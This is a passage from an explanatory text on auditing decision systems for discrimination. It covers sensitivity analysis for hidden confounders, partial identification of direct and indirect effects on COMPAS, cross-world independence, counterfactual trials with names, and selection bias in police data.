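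Kilbertus and colleagues apply this to programs that infer each person's error terms, as in the Level 3 recipe. Their parameter, p_max, is the largest correlation they allow between the error terms of different variables, such as a student's earlier grades and law school test score. A value of 0 means the two variables have no hidden common cause, and values near 1 mean they share nearly all their unrecorded influences.

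To run the test, the researchers build a program that would be fair if the correlation were zero, then fit a second model to the same data with the correlation set to some other value. They use this second model to generate each person's record under another race, and feed that record to the program. The program's counterfactual unfairness is the average squared change in its prediction. The breaking point is the correlation at which this unfairness becomes unacceptable.

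On the law school data, the unfairness rose quickly up to a correlation of about 0.1, stayed nearly flat until about 0.9, and then rose again. The researchers suspect that the first rise comes from a slightly wrong model and the last from numerical instability. A British survey of health service staff, modelled with three correlated error terms, gave a similar curve. In both cases the unfairness stayed below the score for two ordinary programs. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary programs' score measures how far their predictions differ from the fair program's, not how much they would change with race.

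There is also reason to expect low values in this test, because the hidden cause links grades to test scores but not to race. If the fitted equations are flexible enough, the error terms remain mixtures of things that race does not affect, and a program that uses them stays fair. The method also assumes additive noise, so it covers only some of the possibilities consistent with the records.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, deal with hidden causes that are linked to the protected attribute itself, and they don't assume additive noise. They start from the standard fairness model and compute ranges for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Their strength parameter is written Γ. For a two-valued attribute, let π(z) be the share of people with confounders z who have X = x1, and π(z, u) the share among those who also have the hidden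 factor u. Then Γ sets the limits

1/Γ ≤ [π(z) / (1 − π(z))] × [(1 − π(z, u)) / π(z, u)] ≤ Γ

The expression in the middle is the odds of being x1 before the hidden factor is known, divided by the odds once it is known. When Γ is 1, the hidden factor gives no information about X. When half the applicants are men and Γ is 2, knowing the hidden factor can move the chance that an applicant is a man from 50 percent to anywhere between 33 and 67 percent.

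Suppose that at the firm with the test, a hidden factor is linked to sex and affects the test, but offers still depend only on the test. The men's pass rate is then no longer a reliable guide to how the women would have done as men. If Γ is 2, each kind of person is between half and twice as common among the women as among the men. At one extreme, the kinds of men who pass are all half as common among the women, so only 25 percent of the women would have passed had they been men. At the other, the kinds who fail are all half as common, so 75 percent would have passed.

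| Γ | Women's pass rate, had they been men | Average effect on offers to women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 12 points |
| 1.25 | 40% to 60% | 6 to 18 points |
| 1.67 | 30% to 70% | 0 to 24 points |
| 2 | 25% to 75% | −3 to 27 points |

The finding that women lose out holds for values of Γ up to about 1.67. To explain the effect away, a firm would have to name a hidden factor that can shift the chance of being a man from 50 percent to about 63 percent.

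When the strength of the hidden cause is unknown, Schröder and colleagues recommend raising Γ until the range includes zero. An auditor who has some basis for judging the strength might instead set Γ by arguing, for example, that no hidden factor is likely to matter more than a recorded one such as education. In simulations, their ranges contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough, while estimates that ignored the hidden cause were wrong.

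They also train programs to keep the whole range near zero. In one simulation with a hidden cause, the direct effect lay between 6 and 14 points for an ordinary program, between 5 and 6 for one trained on the assumption of no hidden causes, and between 0 and 1 for theirs. On a survey of American prisoners, an ordinary program predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while theirs predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in the survey, so that result illustrates the method but can't confirm that it works.

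The model allows for hidden causes shared by X and each of the other groups of variables, but not for hidden causes shared by the mediators and the outcome. In the bank-loan audit, it would allow for a family's history with the bank but not an applicant's reliability.

An auditor who returns to simple group metrics still faces such problems. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman, 2024) reports sensitivity analyses of common parity metrics on 14 standard datasets, and finds that even minor biases in the data could undermine the results. Those metrics don't need a causal graph, but they do need records that measure the intended variables in the intended population.

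### Why a few hidden states are enough

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) sample many models that fit the records, compute the fairness measure in each, and report the range that covers 95 percent of the results. The method works for any counterfactual measure, provided that every recorded variable has a finite number of values.

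A hidden factor such as family background could have infinitely many states, but Rho and colleagues prove that sampling models with a limited number of states is enough. Suppose there are four yes-or-no variables and one hidden factor that influences all of them. There are 16 possible kinds of record, and their shares add up to 1, so 15 numbers describe the observational distribution. The fairness measure is a sixteenth number. Each state of the hidden factor has its own set of 16 numbers, and the whole model's numbers are a weighted average of these sets. By Carathéodory's theorem, the same average can be obtained from at most 17 of the sets. So for every model there is another with at most 17 hidden states that has the same graph, the same distribution of records and the same value of the fairness measure.

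In general, the number of states a hidden factor needs is the product of the numbers of values that certain recorded variables can take, plus 1. These are the variables connected by hidden factors, together with their direct causes. If several hidden factors connect the same variables, each needs that many states. Limiting hidden factors to this number of states is therefore not an extra assumption about the world.

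The sampler begins by giving each record a random hidden state and choosing functions that reproduce the records. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each record, draw a new hidden state from those that could have produced it, favouring states that are currently common.
2. Rebuild the functions so that they fit the records and their new states.
3. Count the records in each state and draw new probabilities for the states, centred roughly on those counts.
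4. Compute the fairness measure from the functions and probabilities.

In the COMPAS study, Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 rounds of sampling, which still depended on the random start, and kept the next 4,000. They sorted the values from those rounds and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. To check that the sampler had converged, they compared a probability in the sampled models with the same probability in the data.

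The test of the method used 50,000 records simulated from a standard fairness model with four yes-or-no variables. A causal discovery algorithm, which infers possible graphs from patterns of independence in the data, could not rule out hidden causes, so the analysis included two that the true model did not contain. The ranges for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all included the true values. This is encouraging, but one dataset can't show that a 95 percent range contains the true value 95 percent of the time.

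### COMPAS

Rho and colleagues then examined the COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. They studied race, age and sex in turn, each as a two-valued attribute, with the degree of the charge and the number of earlier offences as the other variables. The table gives the 95 percent ranges, with signs changed where necessary so that the three effects add up to the gap in each sampled model.

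| Comparison | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Observed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African-American people, compared with everyone else | 0 | 0 | 23 to 28 points | 25 points |
| People over 30, compared with people under 30 | −45 to −3 points | −11 to −4 points | −26 to 32 points | −20 points |
| Men, compared with women | 0 | −2 to 17 points | −13 to 15 points | 6 points |

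The result for race is the narrowest and the easiest to misread. The direct and indirect effects are zero because the graph contains no causal path from race to the score. Rho and colleagues built this graph from the discovery algorithm's output and their own background knowledge. The sampler draws only models that fit the graph, so no other value was possible. In introducing the standard fairness model, Rho and colleagues mention that judges' racial bias might affect a person's criminal record, but their COMPAS graph omits the path from race through criminal record to the score. Plečko and Bareinboim included that path and, using somewhat different variables, attributed more than half of the racial gap to it.

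Once the graph rules out any effect of race, the spurious effect equals the observed gap, which an auditor can calculate directly from the data without needing bounds. The range of 23 to 28 points reflects sampling error and is about as wide as one would expect with several thousand defendants. Rho and colleagues still regard the spurious effect as unfair, because a program may, for example, infer a person's postcode and use it against African-American defendants.

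For age, the sign of the effect depends on which group is the baseline. In the paper's text, the direct effect of changing people under 30 to over 30 is −24 to 0 points. Its table instead gives 3 to 45 points, because it starts with people over 30 and has the program treat them as under 30. Both results mean that being older lowers the score, but some of the paper's other measures show the opposite. Among people under 30 with more than two earlier offences, being over 30 would raise the chance of a high score by 3 to 37 points if the charge was a misdemeanour, and by 1 to 25 points if it was a felony. The direct effect averaged over everyone is between about 0 and 10 points. These measures concern different groups and different paths, so they need not contradict each other, but an auditor could hardly use them to tell a court whether being older raises or lowers the score.

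The sampler may be part of the problem. Every model that fits the records has the same observed gap, apart from sampling error. But the observed gap for age ranged from −34 to −14 points across the sampled models, so many of them evidently fitted the data poorly. Rho and colleagues also report that the sampler did not converge for young people with few earlier offences.

### What a 95 percent range leaves out

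The linear programme and the sampler produce ranges with different meanings. The linear programme finds the most extreme values that any fitting model allows. The sampler's range covers 95 percent of the fitting models, weighted by a prior, which is a distribution chosen before seeing the data. Adding records doesn't reduce the prior's influence among models that fit the data equally well.

The case of the woman who failed the firm's test shows how much this can matter. Suppose three auditors know the exact pass rates and offer rates but have different priors for the share of passing women who would also have passed as men. The first considers every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The second strongly expects a high share, with a prior density proportional to the ninth power of the share. The third strongly expects a low share, with a prior that is the mirror image of the second's.

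| Prior | 95 percent range for the effect |
| --- | --- |
| All shares equally likely | 18 to 42 points |
| High shares much more likely | 17 to 25 points |
| Low shares much more likely | 35 to 43 points |
| No prior, exact bounds | 17 to 43 points |

The second and third ranges don't overlap, although the auditors agree on the graph and have perfect data. The sampler's prior is harder to describe than these, because it applies to hidden states and functions and only indirectly to the effect. A court that sees a narrow range can't tell how much of the narrowness comes from the evidence.

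Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst-case bounds with the lowest and highest sampled values. This removes much of the prior's influence if the sampler runs long enough, but it may miss extreme models that the prior makes rare. When the linear programme is small enough to solve, its bounds are safer in a legal dispute. The sampler is more useful for graphs with many variables. An auditor who uses it should repeat the analysis with several priors.

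### When a range is too wide to act on

A wide range can settle a case if all of it lies on one side of the legal threshold. If the law tolerates a loss of only 10 points, the woman who failed the test doesn't need to know whether she lost 17 or 43. Critics can fairly object that a range of −26 to 32 points gives a court nothing to act on, because it includes values on both sides of that threshold.

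*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) gives an example of this in an audit for a direct effect of sex, with a compliance threshold of 0.05. The lower end of the confidence interval stayed above the threshold at every strength of hidden cause tested, and was still about 0.21 at the greatest. The finding of non-compliance therefore did not depend on ruling out hidden causes up to that strength. The example was favourable, since a forbidden direct effect was known to exist.

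A narrow range can be misleading too, because it covers only the uncertainty that the graph leaves open. The zero effects of race in the COMPAS study are ranges of zero width, and they would be wrong if race influenced people's criminal records. *Causal Humility* runs different causal discovery procedures on the same Adult data and finds that paths relevant to fairness appear with some, disappear with others and sometimes remain unresolved. An auditor who reports ranges should therefore compute one for each defensible graph and report them all. Rho and colleagues' algorithm can combine several graphs, but they used only one for each attribute in the COMPAS study.

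*Causal Humility* also argues that an audit may legitimately end without a verdict, and that an institution should act in proportion to its evidence. That leaves open which side should lose an undecided case. If courts treat "undecided" as "not proven", a firm gains by keeping poor records, since every missing column makes hidden causes harder to rule out and widens the range. But a firm that did nothing wrong may lose because of facts it never had a chance to record if courts treat "undecided" as a violation. A regulator could reduce both problems by specifying in advance which columns a firm must keep.

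## The case for quantities an experiment could check

Some epidemiologists and statisticians object to the direct and indirect effects, whether an auditor reports them as single numbers or as ranges. Both effects depend on how often the women would get the job if the firm treated them as men but each kept the degree she has as a woman. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) set out the objection that a theory assigning this rate a definite value makes a prediction no experiment on sex and degrees could refute, so a strict empiricist would not call it scientific. These critics prefer quantities that a trial could measure, at least in principle.

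### An assumption about two worlds at once

Imagine two ideal trials. The first assigns each applicant a sex and a degree, and measures how often men with degree w get the job. The second assigns only a sex, and measures how many of the women take degree w. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes how Pearl joins the results of two such trials. For applicants with the same confounders, he multiplies the two rates for each degree and adds up:

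P(Y_{x1, W_x0} = 1) = Σ_w P(Y_{x1, w} = 1) P(W_x0 = w)

The multiplication is valid if the outcome an applicant would have as a man with degree w is unrelated to the degree the same applicant would take as a woman. This is cross-world independence, and in symbols it is

Y_{x1, w} ⊥ W_x0 | Z

where ⊥ means "is independent of". The two sides belong to different worlds, since nobody can be both a man and a woman when the degree is chosen and the firm decides. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain what a check would take. Researchers would have to observe a person under one condition, restore everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person under the other. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the assumption "fundamentally metaphysical".

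### Two worlds made of coins

A small example shows how much can depend on it. Suppose every applicant has two unrecorded traits, A and B, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 (history) or 1 (physics). A is the subject that suits the applicant, and B is the subject the applicant's family would want a son to study. Women take the subject that suits them, so W_x0 = A. Men take the one their family wants, so W_x1 = B. The firm decides whether to hire a woman by tossing a separate fair coin. In the matching world it hires a man if his degree suits him (A = w), and in the clashing world it hires him if his degree does not suit him (A ≠ w). Sex is independent of A, B and the firm's coin, and there are no confounders.

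An experimenter can set sex, the degree, or both. If the experimenter makes everyone a man, their degrees follow B, which carries no information about A, so half of them have a degree that suits them and half get the job. If the experimenter also assigns the degree, it again suits half of them. If the experimenter makes everyone a woman, the firm tosses its coin. Assigning only the degree produces a mixture of these results.

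| | Matching world | Clashing world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women who get the job, with either degree | 50% | 50% |
| Men who get the job, with either degree | 50% | 50% |
| People assigned to be men with a given degree who get the job | 50% | 50% |
| Women who would get the job if treated as men, with their own degrees | 100% | 0% |
| Direct effect | +50 points | −50 points |
| Indirect effect | −50 points | +50 points |

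The women's own degrees always suit them, so if the firm treated them as men, it would hire all of them in the matching world and none in the clashing world. Both worlds produce the same records and the same experimental results, and the formula for the direct effect gives zero in both.

Robins and Richardson derived bounds that do not require cross-world independence, and Andrews and Didelez give them for yes-or-no variables. Let p_w be the share of women with degree w, and let h_w be the share of applicants who would get the job as men with that degree. The share in both groups is at least p_w + h_w − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p_w and h_w. Summing each bound over the degrees and subtracting the women's actual hiring rate gives the range for the direct effect. In the coin example, the range runs from −50 to +50 points, and its endpoints are the direct effects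 in the two worlds.

The same calculation weakens a result from the earlier worked example. Of the women under 40, 30 percent had a degree and 29 percent got the job. Among men under 40, 70 percent of those with a degree and 20 percent of those without one got the job. The formula put the direct effect for these women at 6 points, but without cross-world independence it could be anywhere from −29 to +21 points.

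Andrews and Didelez offer a medical example that may seem less contrived than the two coins. They imagine a gene that slows people's walking by damaging their knees and also causes bad scars after surgery. Knee replacement removes the gene's effect on walking, and people who have no surgery get no surgical scars. Because the gene affects walking speed only without surgery and quality of life only with surgery, it is not an ordinary confounder, but it still breaks cross-world independence.

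Hiring could have the same pattern if teachers steer outspoken girls, but not outspoken boys, away from engineering, and interviewers reward outspokenness only in men. Outspokenness would then affect only the degree among women and only the hiring decision among men.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the standard fairness model can answer that A is a hidden common cause. It affects both the women's degrees and the firm's decisions about men, so the graph needs a dashed arrow between W and Y. The standard fairness model has no such arrow and therefore excludes both coin worlds. Anyone who accepts the model's graph has already accepted cross-world independence, on the grounds that nothing unrecorded influences both degrees and decisions.

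This is correct, and it shows that the assumption was not added separately after the graph, but it does not make the assumption testable. A trial could reveal an ordinary hidden common cause, because men who chose physics would usually do better or worse than men whom an experimenter assigned to physics. The variable A causes no such difference, so an auditor could run every trial on sex and degrees, find that the graph had predicted each result correctly, and still be wrong about the direct effect by 50 points.

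In most audits of human decisions, this extra risk is modest compared with the others. Nobody can assign applicants a sex at birth, so the ordinary assumptions also go untested. Robins and Richardson note that the experiments the empiricist has in mind may be infeasible or unethical, and that they also rest on untestable assumptions. The errors may also be small. Andrews and Didelez simulated their knee example with 327,680 combinations of parameters. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula was off by at most about 4 points at values they considered plausible. But in one of the worst cases, the formula gave a direct effect of −1.7 points when the true effect was −5.5, a difference that would matter to a court with a low threshold.

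The reply is strongest when Y is the output of a program and the auditor has all its inputs. A program that reads only sex, age and degree cannot respond to A, so neither coin world can arise.

### Redefining the effect

*A First Course in Causal Inference* explains that an auditor who doubts cross-world independence can use the same formulas without that assumption by redefining the effects. Under one such definition, the firm treats the women as men, and each woman has a degree drawn at random from those of women her age instead of her own. In the coin example, the true direct effect is then zero, because a random degree suits half of the women. The direct effect of 7.6 points in the worked example could also be correct under this definition. But a woman who complains that the firm rejected her usually wants to know what it would have done with her own degree.

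Another approach splits the protected attribute into components that someone could change separately. One component, X_W, affects only the mediators, and the other, X_Y, affects only the decision. In hiring, X_W might be the sex a person was raised as, and X_Y the sex that the firm infers from the name on a CV. The two always match in the records, but a trial can separate them by sending the firm real women's CVs under men's names. The CVs still list the degrees the applicants earned as women, but the firm believes the applicants are men. The resulting change in their hiring rate is the separable direct effect.

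Robins and Richardson prove that the familiar formula predicts the result of this trial if the graph with the two components is right. The women's degrees respond only to X_W, so their distribution is P(w | x0). The decision responds only to X_Y and the degree, so the firm hires at the rate P(y | x1, w). The trial could show that the formula's prediction of 50 percent is wrong, as it would be in both the matching world, where the firm would hire every woman whose CV carried a man's name, and the clashing world, where it would hire none. Within the trial, A influences both the degree and the decision, so it becomes an ordinary confounder.

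The method needs a believable way to split the attribute into components. Robins and Richardson recommend trying to specify one partly because this shows when the required intervention is implausible. A name is easy to change, but a CV may also mention a women's college or a career break, and an interviewer meets the applicant. The method also has trouble when the attribute affects something that influences both the mediator and the decision. Suppose sex affects which school people attend, and the school affects both their degree and how the firm sees them. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) argues that in such cases the separable indirect effect no longer captures the whole effect through the mediator. The auditor can avoid this by counting the school as one of the mediators, but then can't separate its effect from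 that of the degree.

### Trials with names

Researchers ran trials of this kind long before anyone described them in these terms. In a correspondence study, they send employers fictitious job applications with randomly assigned names. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 CVs, each bearing a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

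Because the names were assigned at random, no hidden cause could link them to the rest of the CV, so the design needs neither a causal graph nor the assumption of cross-world independence. Whether a name can stand for race is a separate question. But the result is an average over invented CVs and covers only the first stage of hiring. To measure the direct effect for the women who applied to a particular firm, an auditor would have to use those women's own CVs and change only the details that indicate sex.

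The same design is much cheaper when a language model reads the applications. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had several widely used models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names and qualifications. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. At a given cut-off, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. An audit that compared Black and white names without regard to sex could have missed part of this pattern.

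### Counterfactual randomisation

An ordinary experiment on sex would replace each person's sex before it could affect anything, so the researcher would never learn what the person would have been like otherwise. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises counterfactual randomisation as keeping the natural value and changing only what some of the later mechanisms receive. Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 2015 for cases where a researcher can record what people were about to choose and then assign them something else.

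Zhang and Bareinboim use it to extend their fairness measures to graphs with hidden common causes, where the formulas based on the records alone can fail. Their Theorem 4 states that the direct, indirect and spurious effects are identifiable if three kinds of quantity are:

- P(w | x), the share of each group with each value of the mediators
- P(y_x | x'), the outcome under x for people whose natural value is x'
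- P(y_{x, w} | x', w'), the outcome under x and w for people whose natural values are x' and w'

The records supply the first, and counterfactual randomisation can supply the other two. The proof uses the same unnesting as the derivation of the direct-effect formula and needs the factor P(y_{x1, w} | x0, w), which is the hiring rate among women who actually have degree w if the firm saw them as men with that degree. This rate is 100 percent in the matching world and zero in the clashing world, so the procedure distinguishes them.

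In the simulation where a direct effect of about −81 points left almost no gap, they applied this method to 5,000 samples from a model with hidden common causes. However, the method assumes that an experimenter can override the attribute and the mediators, which real audits seldom allow.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, give a more practical example. A government wants to know whether a program that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage penalises certain car colours. Colour may also affect speed, because other road users react to a red car. If the auditors lent drivers cars of random colours, the results would combine colour's direct effect on the program's decision with its effect through speed. Instead, they film blue cars and recolour them red in the video. The program then processes footage of a red car travelling at the speed it had when blue,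 so its decisions are direct samples from the nested counterfactual distribution. Comparing the share of cars ticketed in the recoloured and original footage gives the direct effect among drivers of blue cars, even if something unrecorded, such as an obstacle on the road, affects both speed and the program's decision.

The example works because the program gets all its information about colour from the pixels. Raghavan and Bareinboim call such a variable a counterfactual mediator. A name on a standardised CV can also be one if nothing else on the CV reveals the attribute.

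### Which counterfactuals a trial can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim also work out the limits of such experiments. They assume that a person can pass through each causal mechanism only once. For instance, a firm that has decided on an applicant as a woman can't decide afresh on the same applicant as a man. They also suppose that the experimenter can separately change the value each variable passes to every variable it directly affects. Even then, a counterfactual distribution can be sampled only if it never requires two versions of the same variable for one person.

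| Question about the women | What it requires for each woman | Can a trial sample it in principle? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often would they get the job if the firm saw men, with their own degrees? | Her degree as a woman and the decision on her as a man | Yes |
| How often would they get the job if they had been men throughout? | Her degree as a man and the decision on her as a man | Yes |
| How many of those whom the firm rejected would have got the job as men? | The decision on her as a woman and the decision on her as a man | No |

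The "yes" in the second row holds only if an experimenter can change a person's sex as it affects their education, which nobody can do. For the first row, changing a name may be enough. The forbidden path through juvenile offences in the COMPAS example fails the test because it requires two versions of each defendant's juvenile record.

*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the functions, no graph and no collection of trials determines a quantity that no trial could sample even in principle. The data can still narrow the quantity's range. In the worked example, 35.4 percent of the women got the job and 53.0 percent would have got it as men. The paper's bounds imply that between 27 and 82 percent of the rejected women would have got the job as men. The lower figure is for the case where every woman who got the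 job would also have got it as a man. The other 17.6 points of the 53.0 percent must then come from the 64.6 percent whom the firm rejected.

Experimental access can also change how designers train a program. The 2025 paper describes a college with one model for admissions and another for scholarships. The college doesn't want race to decide whether an applicant who passes the admissions screening is refused a scholarship. Ordinary trials give both models a CV with the same name, so these trials can't show what the scholarship model would have done with a different name while the admissions model received the original one. In nearly half of 1,000 simulations, classifiers trained on measures from ordinary trials missed the college's target by more than 5 points. Classifiers trained on measures from trials that varied the name separately for each model almost always met it.

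### What queries to a program settle

An auditor who can submit inputs to a program and read its outputs can submit the same file twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's. A trial on human recruiters cannot do this, because a person can face a recruiter's decision only once. If the program is deterministic, comparing the two outputs shows whether it would have treated that applicant differently. The auditor can therefore detect biases that would cancel out in an average, such as a preference for men among younger applicants and for women among older ones. If the program has a random element, as language models often do, the auditor has to repeat each query and compare the rates for the two versions.

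Suppose the firm in the worked example hires by program, and the program's only inputs are sex, age and degree. By querying the program, the auditor finds that being a man adds 20 percentage points to the chance of getting the job for applicants with a degree and nothing for the others. In the records, 38 percent of the women and 62 percent of the men have a degree. The direct effect is therefore 0.38 × 20 = 7.6 points for the women and 0.62 × 20 = 12.4 points for the men. Both results are the same as before, but the auditor has not had to assume that there are no hidden common causes.

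An auditor cannot detect a proxy for sex by changing only the sex field. If the program infers sex from a hobby or a career break, its answers may stay the same, so the auditor has to vary those clues too. Querying the program also does not test the decisions of any manager who can overrule it.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns the inputs. Men and women in this example differ by 21.6 points, and the queries leave 14.0 of those points unexplained. To divide the 14.0 between indirect and spurious effects, the auditor must know which degrees the women would have taken as men, and a hiring program contains no information about that. The cut-off program from the aptitude test example would pass every query about sex, no matter how much sex had affected the scores it received.

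## Can hidden causes and selection be ruled out?

The formulas for the direct, indirect and spurious effects assume that no unrecorded factor links certain groups of columns. If that assumption is false, an audit can clear a firm that discriminates without anything in the firm's records looking odd.

### Two firms with the same records

Suppose a hidden trait and sex together determine whether applicants pass a test. Among both men and women, 30 percent would pass whatever their sex, 30 percent would fail whatever their sex, and 40 percent would pass only if they were men. There are no confounders, so 30 percent of women and 70 percent of men pass.

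Firm A looks only at the test. It makes an offer to 70 percent of the applicants who pass and 20 percent of those who fail.

Firm B ignores the test and judges the trait at an interview. It makes offers to 70 percent of the applicants who would always pass and 20 percent of those who would never pass. In the middle group, it makes offers to 70 percent of the men but only 20 percent of the women.

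The women who pass are all from the group that would always pass, so 70 percent of them get an offer from Firm B. The women who fail are from the other two groups, and 20 percent of them get an offer. The percentages are the same for men, so the two firms have identical records.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Value from the formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women who get an offer | 35% | 35% | 35% |
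| Women, if treated as men with their own test results | 35% | 55% | 35% |
| Women, if they were men throughout | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Direct effect | 0 | 20 points | 0 |
| Indirect effect | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |

The formulas are correct for Firm A but not for Firm B, which doesn't fit the standard fairness model because the hidden trait affects both the test and the decision. A firm that used B's rule for a quarter of its applicants and A's rule for the rest would also have the same records, with a direct effect of 5 points. If an auditor knows nothing about the hidden trait, the value in the second row of the table could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, given these records.

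(Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the same problem with a different pair of models, but those models do not generate equal data. The rate of positive outcomes for x0 is 33 percent in one and 39 percent in the other.)

A trial could tell these firms apart, even though it could not separate the two worlds made of coins. If an experimenter gave randomly chosen applicants a pass, Firm A would make more offers and Firm B would not. But an auditor who has only the records cannot run that trial.

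### Which hidden cause breaks which measure

Which effects can still be computed depends on which groups of columns the hidden cause connects. The table covers the effects for the x0 group, with the treatment changed first, using the hidden factors from the bank-loan audit. "Lost" means the graph and the records no longer determine the value.

| Hidden cause shared by | Example | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total and spurious effects |
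| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W and Y | Reliability | Lost | Lost | Safe |
| X and W | Parents' wealth | Safe | Lost | Lost |
| Z and W | Parents' wealth | Safe | Lost | Lost |
| X and Y | Family's history with the bank | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Z and Y | Savings | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The total and spurious effects share a column because they add up to the observed gap, so an auditor who knows one can calculate the other. Both can still be computed when a hidden cause affects W and Y, because that cause is unrelated to X among people with the same Z. At both firms, for example, the men's actual rate of 55 percent is the rate the women would have had as men.

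The two rows for hidden causes of Z apply when X and Z also share a hidden cause, as race and postcode do in the bank-loan audit. Comparing people with the same Z would be safe if X and Z were unrelated, or if Z affected X directly, as education affected belief in the invented lawsuit.

A hidden cause of X and W, or of Z and W, makes effects averaged over everyone unidentifiable. The direct effect for the x0 group can still be identified in either case, just as it could in the hiring case when sex and degrees had a hidden common cause. Plečko and Bareinboim say in their appendix that either hidden cause makes every measure unidentifiable, but this direct effect is an exception.

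Splitting W into separate columns can sometimes make a measure computable again, as splitting Z did in an earlier example. One way to do this is with the front-door criterion, which uses a recorded step in the causal chain that the hidden cause does not directly affect. The resulting formulas usually differ from the standard ones. Plečko and Bareinboim offer no remedy of this kind for a hidden cause of X and Y, which they call the most difficult case.

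### Why the records cannot refute the model

A short recipe shows why the standard fairness model can fit any observational distribution, as Zhang and Bareinboim note. Take any table of X, Z, W and Y, and build an artificial population in three steps:

1. Draw each person's X and Z together, at the frequencies in the table.
2. Draw W at random, at the rate the table shows for people with that X and Z.
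3. Draw Y at random, at the rate the table shows for people with that X, Z and W.

Each step uses fresh random numbers, so W and Y share no hidden cause with each other or with X and Z. The resulting population satisfies the standard fairness model and reproduces the table exactly. Applying the recipe to Firm B's records produces Firm A.

Neither a good fit nor accurate prediction of new cases is evidence for the causal model. Only information from outside the dataset can help, such as an extra column that measures the suspected hidden trait. Sensitivity analysis does not show whether such a trait exists.

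### A test on the Berkeley data

Removing arrows from a model can make it testable. If sex had no direct effect on admission at Berkeley, and nothing unrecorded influenced both department and admission, men and women would be admitted at equal rates within each department, so unequal rates would refute that model.

In 1973 Berkeley admitted about 44 percent of its 8,442 male applicants and 35 percent of its 4,321 female applicants. Bickel and his colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's admission rates within departments and concluded that the committees had not discriminated. The statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden factor, such as the applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. If so, Berkeley could be like Firm B.

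In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues look for a test that allows for Kruskal's hidden factor. They ask whether the data are compatible with committees that ignore sex, assuming that nothing unrecorded links sex to department choice or to admission.

If the committees ignore sex, each applicant is someone whom a given department d would either admit or reject, whichever sex they are. The men who apply to d and get in are all people whom d would admit. The women who apply to d and do not get in are all people whom d would reject. These two kinds of people make up 100 percent of each sex, in the same proportions for both, so

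P(applies to d and gets in | man) + P(applies to d and is rejected | woman) ≤ 1

The same holds with the sexes swapped. These are instrumental-variable inequalities, which Pearl introduced in 1995 for variables that affect an outcome only through some other variable. Bhadane and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no attribute and outcome, and any finite number of departments, some model without a direct effect fits the data whenever the data satisfy these inequalities.

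The inequalities can detect extreme bias. Suppose 90 percent of each sex pass a firm's test, and the firm hires 80 percent of the men who pass but only 20 percent of the women who pass. Then 72 percent of all men pass and are hired, and 72 percent of all women pass and are not hired. These add up to 144 percent, above the limit of 100, so the firm must be using sex, whatever hidden trait affects both the test result and the decision. But Firm B satisfies the inequalities easily, since its largest sum is 62 percent.

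Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to a standard extract covering Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million distributions compatible with the data, and every one satisfied the inequalities. They concluded that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these records.

That verdict is right, but the million draws add little to it, because the test could not have detected discrimination in these data. No department in the extract drew more than a third of the applicants of either sex, so no sum could exceed two-thirds. The data would have passed even if every department had admitted all the men and rejected all the women. In principle, a hidden trait could explain even that pattern, by sending men to departments that would admit them and women to departments that would reject them.

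The bounds on the effect itself are just as weak. The department with the most female applicants admitted 34 percent of the women and 37 percent of the men. The formula that Bhadane and colleagues use puts the effect of being a woman on the chance of admission there between −81 and +74 percentage points. A court would learn more from evidence about how the department chose its students.

### Records of people already selected

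Many datasets include only people who passed an earlier filter. Police data cover people whom officers stopped, court data cover people who were arrested, and university data cover people who applied. The standard fairness model has no variable for this selection. If the protected attribute influenced who entered the dataset, the groups may differ in ways it does not record.

In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) study this problem in data on police use of force. They imagine officers who stop white civilians only for serious crimes, such as assault, but stop minority civilians for almost anything. The following made-up figures show the result. Officers see 1,000 civilians from each group, and the two groups behave identically.

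| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops for serious crimes | 100 | 100 |
| Stops for minor matters | 0 | 200 |
| Force used in serious stops | 40 | 50 |
| Force used in minor stops | 0 | 20 |
| Force per recorded stop | 40% | 23% |
| Force per civilian seen | 4% | 7% |

The officers use more force against minority civilians, but an auditor with only the stop records would see the opposite. Of the 70 minority civilians who experienced force, 30 would not have experienced it if they had been white.

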